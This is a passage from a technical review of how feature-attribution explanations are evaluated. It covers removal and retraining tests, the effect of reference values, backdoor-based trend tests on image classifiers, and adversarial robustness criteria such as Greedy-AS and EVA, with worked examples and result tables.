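The second failure is that a fall in the score can have more than one cause. If we black out patches of a photograph that a classifier labels "flatworm", the score may fall because those patches held evidence for a flatworm. It may also fall because the classifier reacts to the black squares, which were absent from its training photographs. A removal test measures only the total fall, so it can't separate the two effects. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

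When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm image, ResNet-50 changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they chose. This happened whether or not the patches were important. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph in a large set, predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

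They then removed the top features from four kinds of explanation: random ones, and LIME explanations of the network itself, of a copy trained from a different random start, and of a different architecture. On ResNet-50, all four removals changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not separate real explanations from random ones. On a vision transformer with dropped tokens, removing the features from the model's own explanations changed predictions fastest and removing random ones changed few. A working test should give that order, but the result does not help someone who has to explain a convolutional network.

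Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network could not use it in that form.

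A random explanation can even score higher than one from an attribution method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this for a model that detects security flaws in code. Deleting the 20% of words that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72.33 percentage points. Deleting the top words from integrated gradients lowered it by almost as much, though the words were quite different. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13 points, a result the paper calls random dominance. He and colleagues also ran a detector for unusual inputs on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It flagged 10.15% of the originals, 64.24% of the photographs with the top features removed, and 99.99% of those with only the top features kept on a black background. By this measure, sufficiency tests, which keep only the top features, produce unusual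 inputs even more often than comprehensiveness tests, which remove them.

### Rankings that depend on the reference value

Picard and colleagues argue that these problems make the choice of reference value a choice of winner. They show that this happens even with a linear model, where nothing is out of distribution and the mathematics is exact. Replacing feature i with a value r lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − r), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The best deletion curve comes from removing the features with the largest falls first. For example, if S = 2x₁ + 4x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, the best order changes with r:

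| Reference value | Fall from removing x₁ | Fall from removing x₂ | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1.8 | 2.4 | x₂, x₁ |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.8 | 0.4 | x₁, x₂ |
| 1 (white) | −0.2 | −1.6 | x₁, x₂ |

When black replaces the removed features, the best order ranks features by weight times value. Picard and colleagues prove that RISE, leave-one-out and integrated gradients all produce this order on linear models when they also use black. When grey or white replaces the removed features, the same order is the worst available here.

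They also present a proof, which contains a sign error, that the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Adding this noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so removing the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion curve. This is the reverse of the gradient's order. The broader argument still holds, because the best order for noise differs from the best order when removed features are set to black.

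Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods for deep networks on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50. They replaced removed features with eleven reference values: zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the dataset's average and median colours, the image's own average, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies. The methods' deletion rankings changed so much with the reference value that a researcher could choose a value to favour a particular method. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer tested with nine reference values.

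Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings on ResNet-50, but only slightly steadier on the transformer. Picard and colleagues do not count the ResNet-50 result in insertion's favour, because an insertion curve starts from an image made up entirely of the reference value. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The steady insertion ranking may therefore mainly reflect how soon each method makes the image look like a photograph again. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten reference values and twelve methods, and the rankings still changed.

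They argue that a good reference value should remove information without making the image strange. They measured information removal by how far the network's class outputs shrink, and strangeness by the distance between the image and its nearest training example in the network's internal features. Standard values that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other. Some also introduced evidence for a class, since ResNet-50 often made a confident prediction when given an image containing only the reference value.

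Picard and colleagues compute a reference image for each model and use it to replace the removed parts of every photograph. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations just before the final layer to zero, so that the final layer receives no signal. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The image gave a better trade-off between lowering the class outputs and staying close to the training data than the eleven standard values did. This is partly by construction, since zero activations directly lower the outputs and also limit the distance to the training data. They do not show that the resulting ranking of methods is more accurate, which would require a test where the important features were planted and therefore known.

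### Retraining the model on altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic answer, remove and retrain (ROAR). If altered images are strange to the model, one can train a model on altered images:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, five for each setting.
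4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The faster it falls as more pixels go, the better the attribution method.

The first check of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. Without retraining, removing features in the order given by a ranking that put those four last still lowered accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

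The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant) did worse than a random ranking on all three photograph datasets and at every level of removal. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions over several noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over those copies.

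Later work gives reasons to doubt that this finding was about faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. If the husky classifier is retrained with the snow removed, for example, the new network can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy then holds up, so ROAR gives a low score to an attribution that correctly identified the snow. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of the key features in the dataset, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that it concerns the features that matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction.

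The shape or position of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object, the test blanks it out, and a new network trained on the blanked images learns to use the position of the blank. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

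Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels hard to spot and avoids retraining. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each adjacent pixel 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

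Rong and colleagues used eight attribution methods to check whether different versions of the test rank them alike:

| Rank correlation between | Fixed fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the highest first and the lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining and not retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining and not retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

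Removing the highest-ranked pixels first corresponds to deletion, and removing the lowest-ranked first corresponds to insertion run backwards. The film review showed that these two tests can disagree even when every number is exact, so we shouldn't expect a correlation of 1. But the correlation's rise from about zero to about 0.6 suggests that much of the disagreement on images came from what replaced the removed pixels.

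Tests that agree can still be wrong, because they can share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the images, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81.

Their comparison of two random explanations suggests why. A retrained network still identified 70.99% of bird photographs after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.15% after the removal of one random rectangle covering half of the image. A solid block can remove a whole bird, while scattered gaps remove little information, as Yeh and colleagues observed. ROAR therefore favours attributions that form blocks. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues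 noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

### Keeping the top features instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues offer another explanation for ROAR's results in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay in the image. These features can carry a lot of information about the correct class. Suppose a wing shape adds 1 to a network's raw output for "kite" and 2 to its output for "hawk". The final probabilities depend on how the outputs compare, so the wing shape lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative score. Once the stronger evidence for a kite has been removed, a retrained network can learn to use the wing shape and stay accurate.

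One fix is to rank features by absolute value, so that strongly negative ones are removed too. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and measure how well the network performs, which tests sufficiency rather than comprehensiveness. They also briefly adjust the network's final layer instead of retraining the whole network. This leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the test reflects the original model more closely, and it can be 100 times faster.

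Their summary measure is the area between two accuracy curves, one from keeping the top features and one from removing the features with the largest absolute scores. Higher is better, and on ImageNet the results were:

| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | Swin, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 9.58 | 14.43 |
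| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients (many reference images) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients does well on ResNet-50 but is barely distinguishable from random on Swin. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path from the reference image. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the output of the function (x₁ − x₂)² at 0, so both features score 0, even though changing either alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path avoids this exact cancellation, which fits the strong result for the smoothed version.

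The sign problem is real, but the evidence for the new test is weaker. Cai and colleagues support the test partly by showing that it ranks integrated gradients first on three smaller datasets, as they expected from theory. The test also fills gaps with the same reference value that integrated gradients uses, and the linear model showed that such a match can favour a method. They also explained integrated gradients' poor results differently in two cases, blaming the test for those under ROAR and the method for those on Swin.

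In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid training on any particular explanation. They fine-tune the model once on inputs with random parts missing, then test explanations by removing a random portion of the top-ranked features, never more than was missing during fine-tuning. To check the test, they degraded attribution methods with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew in advance how the resulting explanations should rank. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier removal tests across images, text and time series.

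Testing an adjusted model tests the model in use only if its owner adopts the adjusted version. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach for text by training RoBERTa, a language model, to handle masked words as ordinary input. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets, so the same model can be both used and tested.

### Following a known trend

He et al. avoid removing features altogether. Their trend-based tests change the model or the input in a way that has a trackable effect, then check whether the explanation changes correspondingly. For two of the tests, they train an image classifier with a backdoor, so that a small white square in the corner makes it predict a chosen class.

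The first test saves copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. For a photograph with the square, the probability of the chosen class rises from copy to copy, and the share of the square among the top 10% of features should rise with it. The second test uses one finished model and reveals the square gradually, from 10% to 100%. The third uses ordinary training, without a backdoor. As training converges, the model's error changes less and less between saved copies, and the list of top features should also change less and less. Each test measures the correlation between the two trends, where 1 is perfect agreement.

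On handwritten digits, three methods scored best on both the new trend tests and ordinary removal tests: integrated gradients, a smoothed and squared version of it, and leave-one-out applied to patches. On CIFAR-10, removal tests showed little difference between the methods, and random removal beat most of them. The same three methods still scored best on the trend tests, with average correlations of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.71. On the code-flaw detector, even the best two methods averaged only 0.45 and 0.30.

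These tests are useful because part of the correct answer is planted in advance, but each covers only part of faithfulness. In the second test the model never changes, so a program that marks bright corners without using the model could follow the growing square and do well. It would fail the first test, where the photograph stays the same. The third test checks when an explanation changes but not whether it identifies the right features. In He and colleagues' illustrations, the plain gradient has a correlation of 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second, so a good result on one test is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

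### What to report

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues note in *BEE* that there is no consensus on either reference values or metrics. Checking that the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′) does not settle the choice of reference value. Sarpong and Commey observe that methods designed to add up pass this check trivially, and they do so for any x′.

A removal result should therefore state the reference value, the order of removal and the share of features removed. Procedural details that seem minor can also change the result. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), changing how image patches were revealed raised the total measured response by roughly 80%, but most of the increase did not come from evidence for the class.

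The test is also worth repeating with several reference values that fail in different ways, such as black, the average colour and ROAD's fill. Hsieh and colleagues do this with their own set of values. At least one value should differ from the one the attribution method uses. For images, the results by Song and colleagues suggest including two random rankings, one of scattered pixels and one of solid blocks, because a blocky heat map can beat scattered pixels without containing any information about the model. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are.

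The results for each reference value should appear separately, along with how much they vary across inputs and, if the model is retrained, across training runs. If method A beats method B with black as the reference value but loses with grey, averaging the two results would hide that the test has not established which method is better.

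## Choosing and scoring features by small worst-case changes

Removal tests depend on the reference value because they have to replace the removed feature with something. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this by leaving every feature in place and looking for the smallest change in its value that makes the model predict a different class. If slightly changing a few pixels makes the classifier label a "7" as a "9", the prediction depended on those pixels, whatever their colour. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often invisibly, to make a model get them wrong.

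### Robustness-S

For any set S of features, Robustness-S is the size of the smallest change within S that alters the predicted class:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

Here f(x) is the predicted class and δ is a list of changes, one per feature. Hsieh and colleagues measure the size ‖δ‖ by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If no change to the features in S alters the class, Robustness-S is infinite.

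Two assumptions turn this into a test of an explanation. While the important features stay fixed, changes to the others should have a weaker influence on the prediction. And when only the important features may change, even small changes should alter it easily. A relevant set R therefore gets two scores:

- Robustness-rest, where only the features outside R may change (high is good)
- Robustness-R, where only the features in R may change (low is good)

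Robustness-rest is the worst-case counterpart of sufficiency, and Robustness-R is the worst-case counterpart of comprehensiveness. To score a whole ranking of pixels, Hsieh and colleagues compute both measures for the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% of pixels, and take the area under each curve.

Two of the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, PGI and PGU, are versions of the same two tests that use randomly sampled changes instead of worst-case ones. PGI changes the top-ranked features and is better when the average effect on the score is large, while PGU changes the remaining features and is better when that effect is small.

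### Sensitive features and large contributions

In a linear model, Robustness-S has an exact formula. Suppose a classifier gives three features the weights 4, 3 and 0, adds a constant of −7, and predicts "yes" when the total is above 0. For the input (1, 5, 2), the total is 4 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 0 × 2 − 7 = 12. A change has to take away all 12 to alter the class. Within S, a change of size ‖δ‖ can lower the total by at most ‖w_S‖ × ‖δ‖, where w_S is the list of weights in S, and it achieves this by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. Robustness-S is therefore 12/‖w_S‖:

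| Features in S | Robustness-S | Total after setting them to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/4 = 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 12/3 = 4 | −3 |
| 3 | infinite | 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 12/5 = 2.4 | −7 |

If the relevant set can hold only one feature, feature 1 is the better choice on both criteria. It has the lower Robustness-R (3 against 4) and leaves the higher Robustness-rest (4 against 3). Deletion to zero ranks feature 2 first, because removing it takes 15 off the total and changes the class, while removing feature 1 takes off only 4. The rankings differ because feature 2 contributed more to this prediction, but the model's output changes more per unit of feature 1.

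Hsieh and colleagues suggest that good scores on their criteria should roughly carry over to insertion and deletion, since a prediction that survives the worst changes will also survive removal. This is guaranteed only when removal is a small enough change. In the example, with feature 1 as the relevant set, the prediction survives any change to the other features smaller than 4, but setting features 2 and 3 to 0 is a change of √(5² + 2²), about 5.4, and alters the class. Replacing most of a photograph is usually a far larger change than the smallest adversarial one, so the guarantee seldom applies to real insertion tests.

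In a linear model with the Euclidean norm, the two criteria always agree on which of two sets is better, because the squared weights inside and outside R add up to a fixed total. They can conflict in other models. Suppose a lender approves a couple if at least one partner's income is above an income threshold and their deposit is above a deposit threshold. On a common scale, both incomes are 0.5 above the income threshold and the deposit is 2 above the deposit threshold.

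If the relevant set is the first income, Robustness-rest is 2, because the second income no longer matters and only the deposit can alter the decision. If the relevant set is the deposit, Robustness-rest is 0.71, the size of a change that lowers both incomes by 0.5. The first income is therefore the better set by Robustness-rest. Robustness-R favours the deposit, because lowering it by 2 alters the decision, while no change to the first income alone does. Removing the reference value therefore does not resolve the conflict between "enough" and "needed".

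### Estimating the smallest change

Finding the exact smallest change is intractable for a modern deep network. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of constructing adversarial examples:

1. Choose a maximum size for the change.
2. Compute the gradient and move the input in the direction that most weakens the predicted class.
3. Reset any change outside S to zero, and shrink the rest if it is over the maximum.
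4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 steps in all.
5. If the class has changed, try a smaller maximum. If not, try a larger one.

Any change that PGD finds alters the class, so the smallest change that does so can't be larger, and PGD gives an upper bound on its size. On Robustness-rest, where higher scores are better, an overestimate makes the relevant set look better than it is, because the other features seem to matter less than they do. On Robustness-R, where lower scores are better, an overestimate makes the set look worse.

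The error can be large. For example, if the one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat changes class when its output falls below 0.5, the true Robustness-S at x = 2 is 1.5. But the gradient there is 0, so PGD cannot move from that point and finds no class change unless it also tries other starting points. A comparison of two relevant sets is fair only if the attack works about equally well on both.

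Verification methods, which prove that no change below a certain size alters the class, give a lower bound instead. Hsieh and colleagues did not use them because they were too slow and their bounds were often too loose.

### Searching with Greedy-AS

The same criteria can also select the features. Because plain greedy search can miss features that matter only together, Hsieh and colleagues propose a variant called Greedy-AS, for "aggregation score", which optimises one of the two criteria at a time:

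1. Start with an empty relevant set.
2. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the features not yet chosen. Add each to the current relevant set and estimate the criterion for the combination with PGD.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the criterion from which features each subset contained.
4. Move the best 5% of features into the relevant set. These have the highest coefficients when the aim is to raise Robustness-rest, and the lowest when the aim is to lower Robustness-R.
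5. Repeat from step 2 until the set is large enough.

In the first round, the regression coefficients estimate Banzhaf values computed from the robustness criterion instead of the model's score. Later rounds estimate these values given the features already chosen, so they put more weight on how a feature combines with the most important ones.

The definition can be changed slightly so that the attack must reach one particular class, rather than any class other than the original. This gives targeted explanations, which answer questions such as "why 7 and not 9?" For a handwritten 7, the explanation against 9 marks the black area at the upper left, where extra white pixels would close the loop of a 9. The explanation against 2 marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would make a 2. Methods that use black as their reference value cannot mark those pixels. The published examples are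 persuasive, but they are a few pictures of digits, where a reader can easily see which stroke is missing.

### Results on the method's own criteria

Hsieh and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random examples from each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (ImageNet) and questions sorted into ten topics (Yahoo! Answers). On text, they compared only the top five words and made the changes to the vectors that represent words in the model. All methods that need a reference value used zero. Besides the familiar methods, they included BBMP, which optimises a mask over the image, and CFX, which finds a similar input with a different prediction and names the features that differ.

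In this table of areas under the curves, "rest" is Robustness-rest (high is good) and "R" is Robustness-R (low is good):

| Method | MNIST rest | MNIST R | ImageNet rest | ImageNet R | Yahoo! rest | Yahoo! R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 | 1.96 | 2.99 |
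| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 | 1.74 | 4.04 |
| BBMP | 78.58 | 176.61 | 21.56 | 158.01 | – | – |
| CFX | 69.88 | 102.81 | 27.12 | 46.10 | 1.95 | 2.96 |
| Random | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 | 1.71 | 7.64 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

Greedy-AS ranks first in every column, which mainly shows that the search works. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that this result is unsurprising because the method is designed to optimise these criteria.

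The plain gradient is second in four of the six columns. On ImageNet, neither its Robustness-R nor that of CFX differs significantly from that of Greedy-AS. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the gradient does well because it has no reference value. The linear example suggests a more direct reason. In that example, the weights are the gradient, and picking the features with the largest weights is the best choice under both criteria. Deep networks are close to linear over short enough distances, so the gradient will do well on a criterion based on small changes. Hsieh and colleagues report that the gradient takes 0.024 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while SHAP takes 112 seconds and Greedy-AS takes 136 seconds to find the top 20% of pixels.

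Random rankings beat SHAP, leave-one-out and BBMP on Robustness-R for ImageNet, which resembles the random dominance that He and colleagues found in removal tests. A likely reason is that a random fifth of the pixels includes about a fifth of the sensitive ones, while a compact mask over one part of the photograph can include far fewer. This happened in only one of the six columns, and Hsieh and colleagues did not test whether the differences were significant. Still, it is a reason not to treat Robustness-R as a general measure of how informative an explanation is.

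To find out which part of Greedy-AS helps, Hsieh and colleagues also ran it with a single regression and no repetition, and compared both with plain greedy search:

| Version | MNIST rest | MNIST R | ImageNet rest | ImageNet R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Single regression | 86.37 | 83.59 | 24.54 | 47.07 |
| Plain greedy | 83.57 | 171.56 | 21.16 | 58.45 |

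The regression accounts for most of the gain on Robustness-R, while repeating it matters more for Robustness-rest. On ImageNet, plain greedy search does worse than a random ranking on Robustness-R (58.45 against 56.11), although it optimises that criterion. Changing one pixel rarely changes how a photograph is classified, so the search probably has little information for choosing the first features.

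### Results on insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion are a better check, because Greedy-AS does not optimise them. When absent features were replaced with random values, it had the best score on both measures for MNIST and Yahoo! Answers. It also had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 183.66 against 150.81 for expected gradients. Its ImageNet deletion score was 219.52, worse than SHAP's 143.27 (lower is better). Significance tests found no significant difference between Greedy-AS and the plain gradient, integrated gradients or CFX, and it was significantly better only than leave-one-out and BBMP. The tests did not include expected gradients, which had the second-best insertion score on all three datasets.

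Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP wins on deletion because it highlights pixels that are vulnerable to change but aren't meaningful, since its heat maps for ImageNet look noisy. The same suspicion applies to Greedy-AS, which is designed to find vulnerable pixels. Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions it picks may still be meaningful, and point to examples such as the face of a Maltese dog, but a sensible-looking region is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

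They then repeated the comparison with other reference values, where 0 is black and 1 is white. These are some of the insertion scores on MNIST, where high is good:

| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 802.57 | 424.45 | 317.55 | 204.92 | 206.54 | 177.12 |
| Leave-one-out | 706.63 | 453.29 | 189.87 | 125.73 | 128.71 | 121.99 |
| SHAP | 656.55 | 412.87 | 136.51 | 79.28 | 89.83 | 125.93 |
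| Expected gradients | 450.37 | 341.05 | 382.31 | 285.66 | 276.48 | 228.64 |
| Greedy-AS | 502.32 | 455.74 | 479.92 | 325.47 | 313.66 | 270.75 |

Integrated gradients, leave-one-out and SHAP take the first three places when the test uses black, which these methods also use. SHAP's score falls from 656.55 when the test uses 0 (black) to 79.28 when it uses 0.75. Greedy-AS is fourth with black and first with every other value. Hsieh and colleagues describe it as stable among the top methods, which is somewhat overstated, since it comes sixth of nine on MNIST deletion with black.

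Black is also the most natural value for an "absent" pixel in these digits, because the empty background is black. Greedy-AS marks some black pixels because turning them white would make a different digit, but marking them cannot improve its score on a test that fills the gaps with black. The pattern is similar on Yahoo! Answers, where SHAP's insertion score is 8.63 with zeros as the reference value, compared with 3.64 for Greedy-AS. The results therefore support Greedy-AS as a method that does not depend on a particular reference value, but they don't show that it is more faithful when a good reference value exists.

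Hsieh and colleagues also checked that the explanation depends on the model by replacing the network's last layer with random weights and comparing the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes reveals little about that layer. The rank correlation was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.18 for Greedy-AS, 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for leave-one-out. This rules out the worst failure, a method that ignores the model, but they ran no experiment in which the correct explanation was known in advance, and their user study on text measured agreement with people.

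### Bounds instead of attacks

In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023) object that a damaging change may exist even when the PGD attack fails to find one. They also point out that Greedy-AS and the usual estimate of Robustness-R rely on the same attack, so the measure may favour Greedy-AS by missing the same changes. Their alternative, EVA, calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input within a fixed distance ε of x.

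EVA uses these limits to compute how far any other class could overtake the predicted class. It does this once with all features free to change and once with a group of features held fixed. The group's score is the difference between the two results.

In the linear example with ε = 3, changing all the features can lower the total from 12 to −3, which puts the other class ahead by 3. With feature 1 fixed, the total can fall only to 3, so the other class stays at least 3 behind, and feature 1 scores 3 − (−3) = 6. With feature 2 fixed, the total can fall to 0, so feature 2 scores 0 − (−3) = 3. EVA ranks the features in the same order as Robustness-S, but it needs only one calculation with all features free to change and one more for each group.

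For deep networks, the limits are looser than the true extremes. EVA subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not a bound on the true difference. The search is therefore guaranteed to account for every allowed change, but the scores are not guaranteed to be correct. The tightness of the limits matters in practice. On MNIST, the insertion score was 0.588 with the loosest of four ways of calculating the limits and 0.736 with the tightest.

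Fel and colleagues scored a 12 × 12 grid of image cells and averaged the results over 500 images. For ImageNet, they used a version without guarantees, which samples changed images to estimate the limits at a late layer and calculates only the remaining steps:

| Method | MNIST insertion (high is good) | MNIST deletion (low is good) | MNIST Robustness-R (low is good) | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet Robustness-R |
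|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.633 | 0.193 | 0.071 | 0.126 | 0.057 | 0.769 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.497 | 0.260 | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.612 |
| EVA | 0.736 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.289 | 0.070 | 0.758 |

Greedy-AS again has the best Robustness-R score, but on MNIST it has the worst insertion and deletion scores of the nine methods tested. Hsieh and colleagues, who also filled the gaps with random values, had found it best on both. The two experiments differ in the network, the use of grid cells instead of pixels and the number of subsets Greedy-AS samples, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Its good insertion and deletion scores therefore don't carry over reliably to other settings. EVA scores much better than Greedy-AS on insertion and deletion, but only slightly better than the plain gradient on Robustness-R.

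According to a theorem in the same paper, EVA finds the best possible set under Robustness-R once the set is large enough to include every feature that the closest adversarial change alters. In the linear example, that change alters features 1 and 2, so the theorem guarantees only that these two come before feature 3. In a photograph, the closest change by the Euclidean norm may alter nearly every pixel, in which case the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a short explanation. The theorem also assumes that the extremes are computed exactly, but EVA only bounds them.

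One version of EVA samples changes at random instead. On CIFAR-10, it had a slightly better Robustness-R than EVA itself (0.022 against 0.025) but took about 15 times as long. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, considers the sampling version less relevant because it offers no guarantee.

EVA's main advantage over Greedy-AS is speed. Fel and colleagues count more than 50,000 attacks for a single Greedy-AS explanation. EVA explained 500 digits in 1.29 seconds, while Greedy-AS took 335 seconds. For 100 ImageNet photographs, EVA took 6,454 seconds, while Greedy-AS took 18,005 seconds according to one table and 180,056 according to another. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) could not use Greedy-AS on 224 × 224 pixel chest X-rays.

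### What counts as a small change

Worst-case tests need no reference value, but they need a way to compare the sizes of changes to different features. Suppose someone records feature 1 of the linear example in units ten times smaller. Its value goes from 1 to 10 and its weight from 4 to 0.4, so every prediction stays the same. Its Robustness-S rises from 3 to 12/0.4 = 30, while that of feature 2 is still 4, so the ranking reverses. Setting feature 1 to zero still changes the prediction by 0.4 × 10 = 4, as it did before the change of units.

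This is less of a problem for images, where all pixels share a scale, than for a loan application that lists income in dollars and age in years. Dividing each column by its spread in the dataset is a reasonable convention, but it makes the explanation depend on the other applicants in the dataset, and it still treats a typical difference in age as equal to a typical difference in debt.

The evaluator must also choose a norm to measure the size of a change. Suppose a total of 12 must be removed, and one pair of features has weights 5 and 1 while another has weights 4 and 3. Under the Euclidean norm, the first pair needs a smaller change (2.35 against 2.40). If size means the largest change to any single feature, the second pair needs a smaller change (1.71 against 2).

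A harder objection is that the worst change may never occur. In a linear model of a photograph with 150,528 numbers, a random change typically moves the model's output by about 1/388 as much as the worst change of the same size. The worst change needs thousands of tiny adjustments to line up with the model's weights, and a shift in lighting or camera angle is unlikely to produce that. Other kinds of input have a similar problem, since an altered word vector may not correspond to any word, and a count of missed payments cannot rise by 0.3.

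The husky classifier relies on snow, but a faint pattern on the dog's fur might also flip its prediction. Robustness-R would then favour the fur. An explanation based on the fur would be true of the model and useful to someone defending it against attack, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know why the classifier keeps mistaking huskies for wolves. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) similarly criticises another adversarial method, saying it may focus too much on sensitivity to small changes and neglect features that are critical in normal inputs.

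Worst-case tests suit questions about small changes, such as whether someone could evade a fraud detector or whether a minor error in a form could have decided a borderline application. A removal test with a defensible reference value is better suited to questions about which features contributed most.

### Explanation stability

Robustness-S concerns changes in the prediction. It is easy to confuse with explanation stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, usually while the prediction stays the same. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have used "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas. The survey also covers what happens to explanations when the model changes, or when someone changes a setting of the explanation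 method, such as the number of samples in LIME.

Hsieh and colleagues measured instability on MNIST by comparing the top 20% of pixels for an image with the top 20% for images within a distance of 0.1. The score is the largest share of those pixels that drops out, so 0 means the set never changes and 1 means it can change completely. Their printed formula uses the largest overlap instead of the smallest, which would make every score 0. Expected gradients scored 0.20, leave-one-out 0.31, integrated gradients 0.38, the plain gradient 0.45 and SHAP 0.52. Greedy-AS scored 0.61, the worst result apart from random rankings at 0.85.

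If an explanation is unstable, two nearly identical loan applicants could receive different reasons for the same refusal. But the model itself may cause the instability. For example, if a model returns the larger of two numbers, its gradient gives all the credit to the first number at (1.00, 0.99) and to the second at (0.99, 1.00), while the output stays at 1.00. The explanation changes because the model has switched from returning one input to returning the other.

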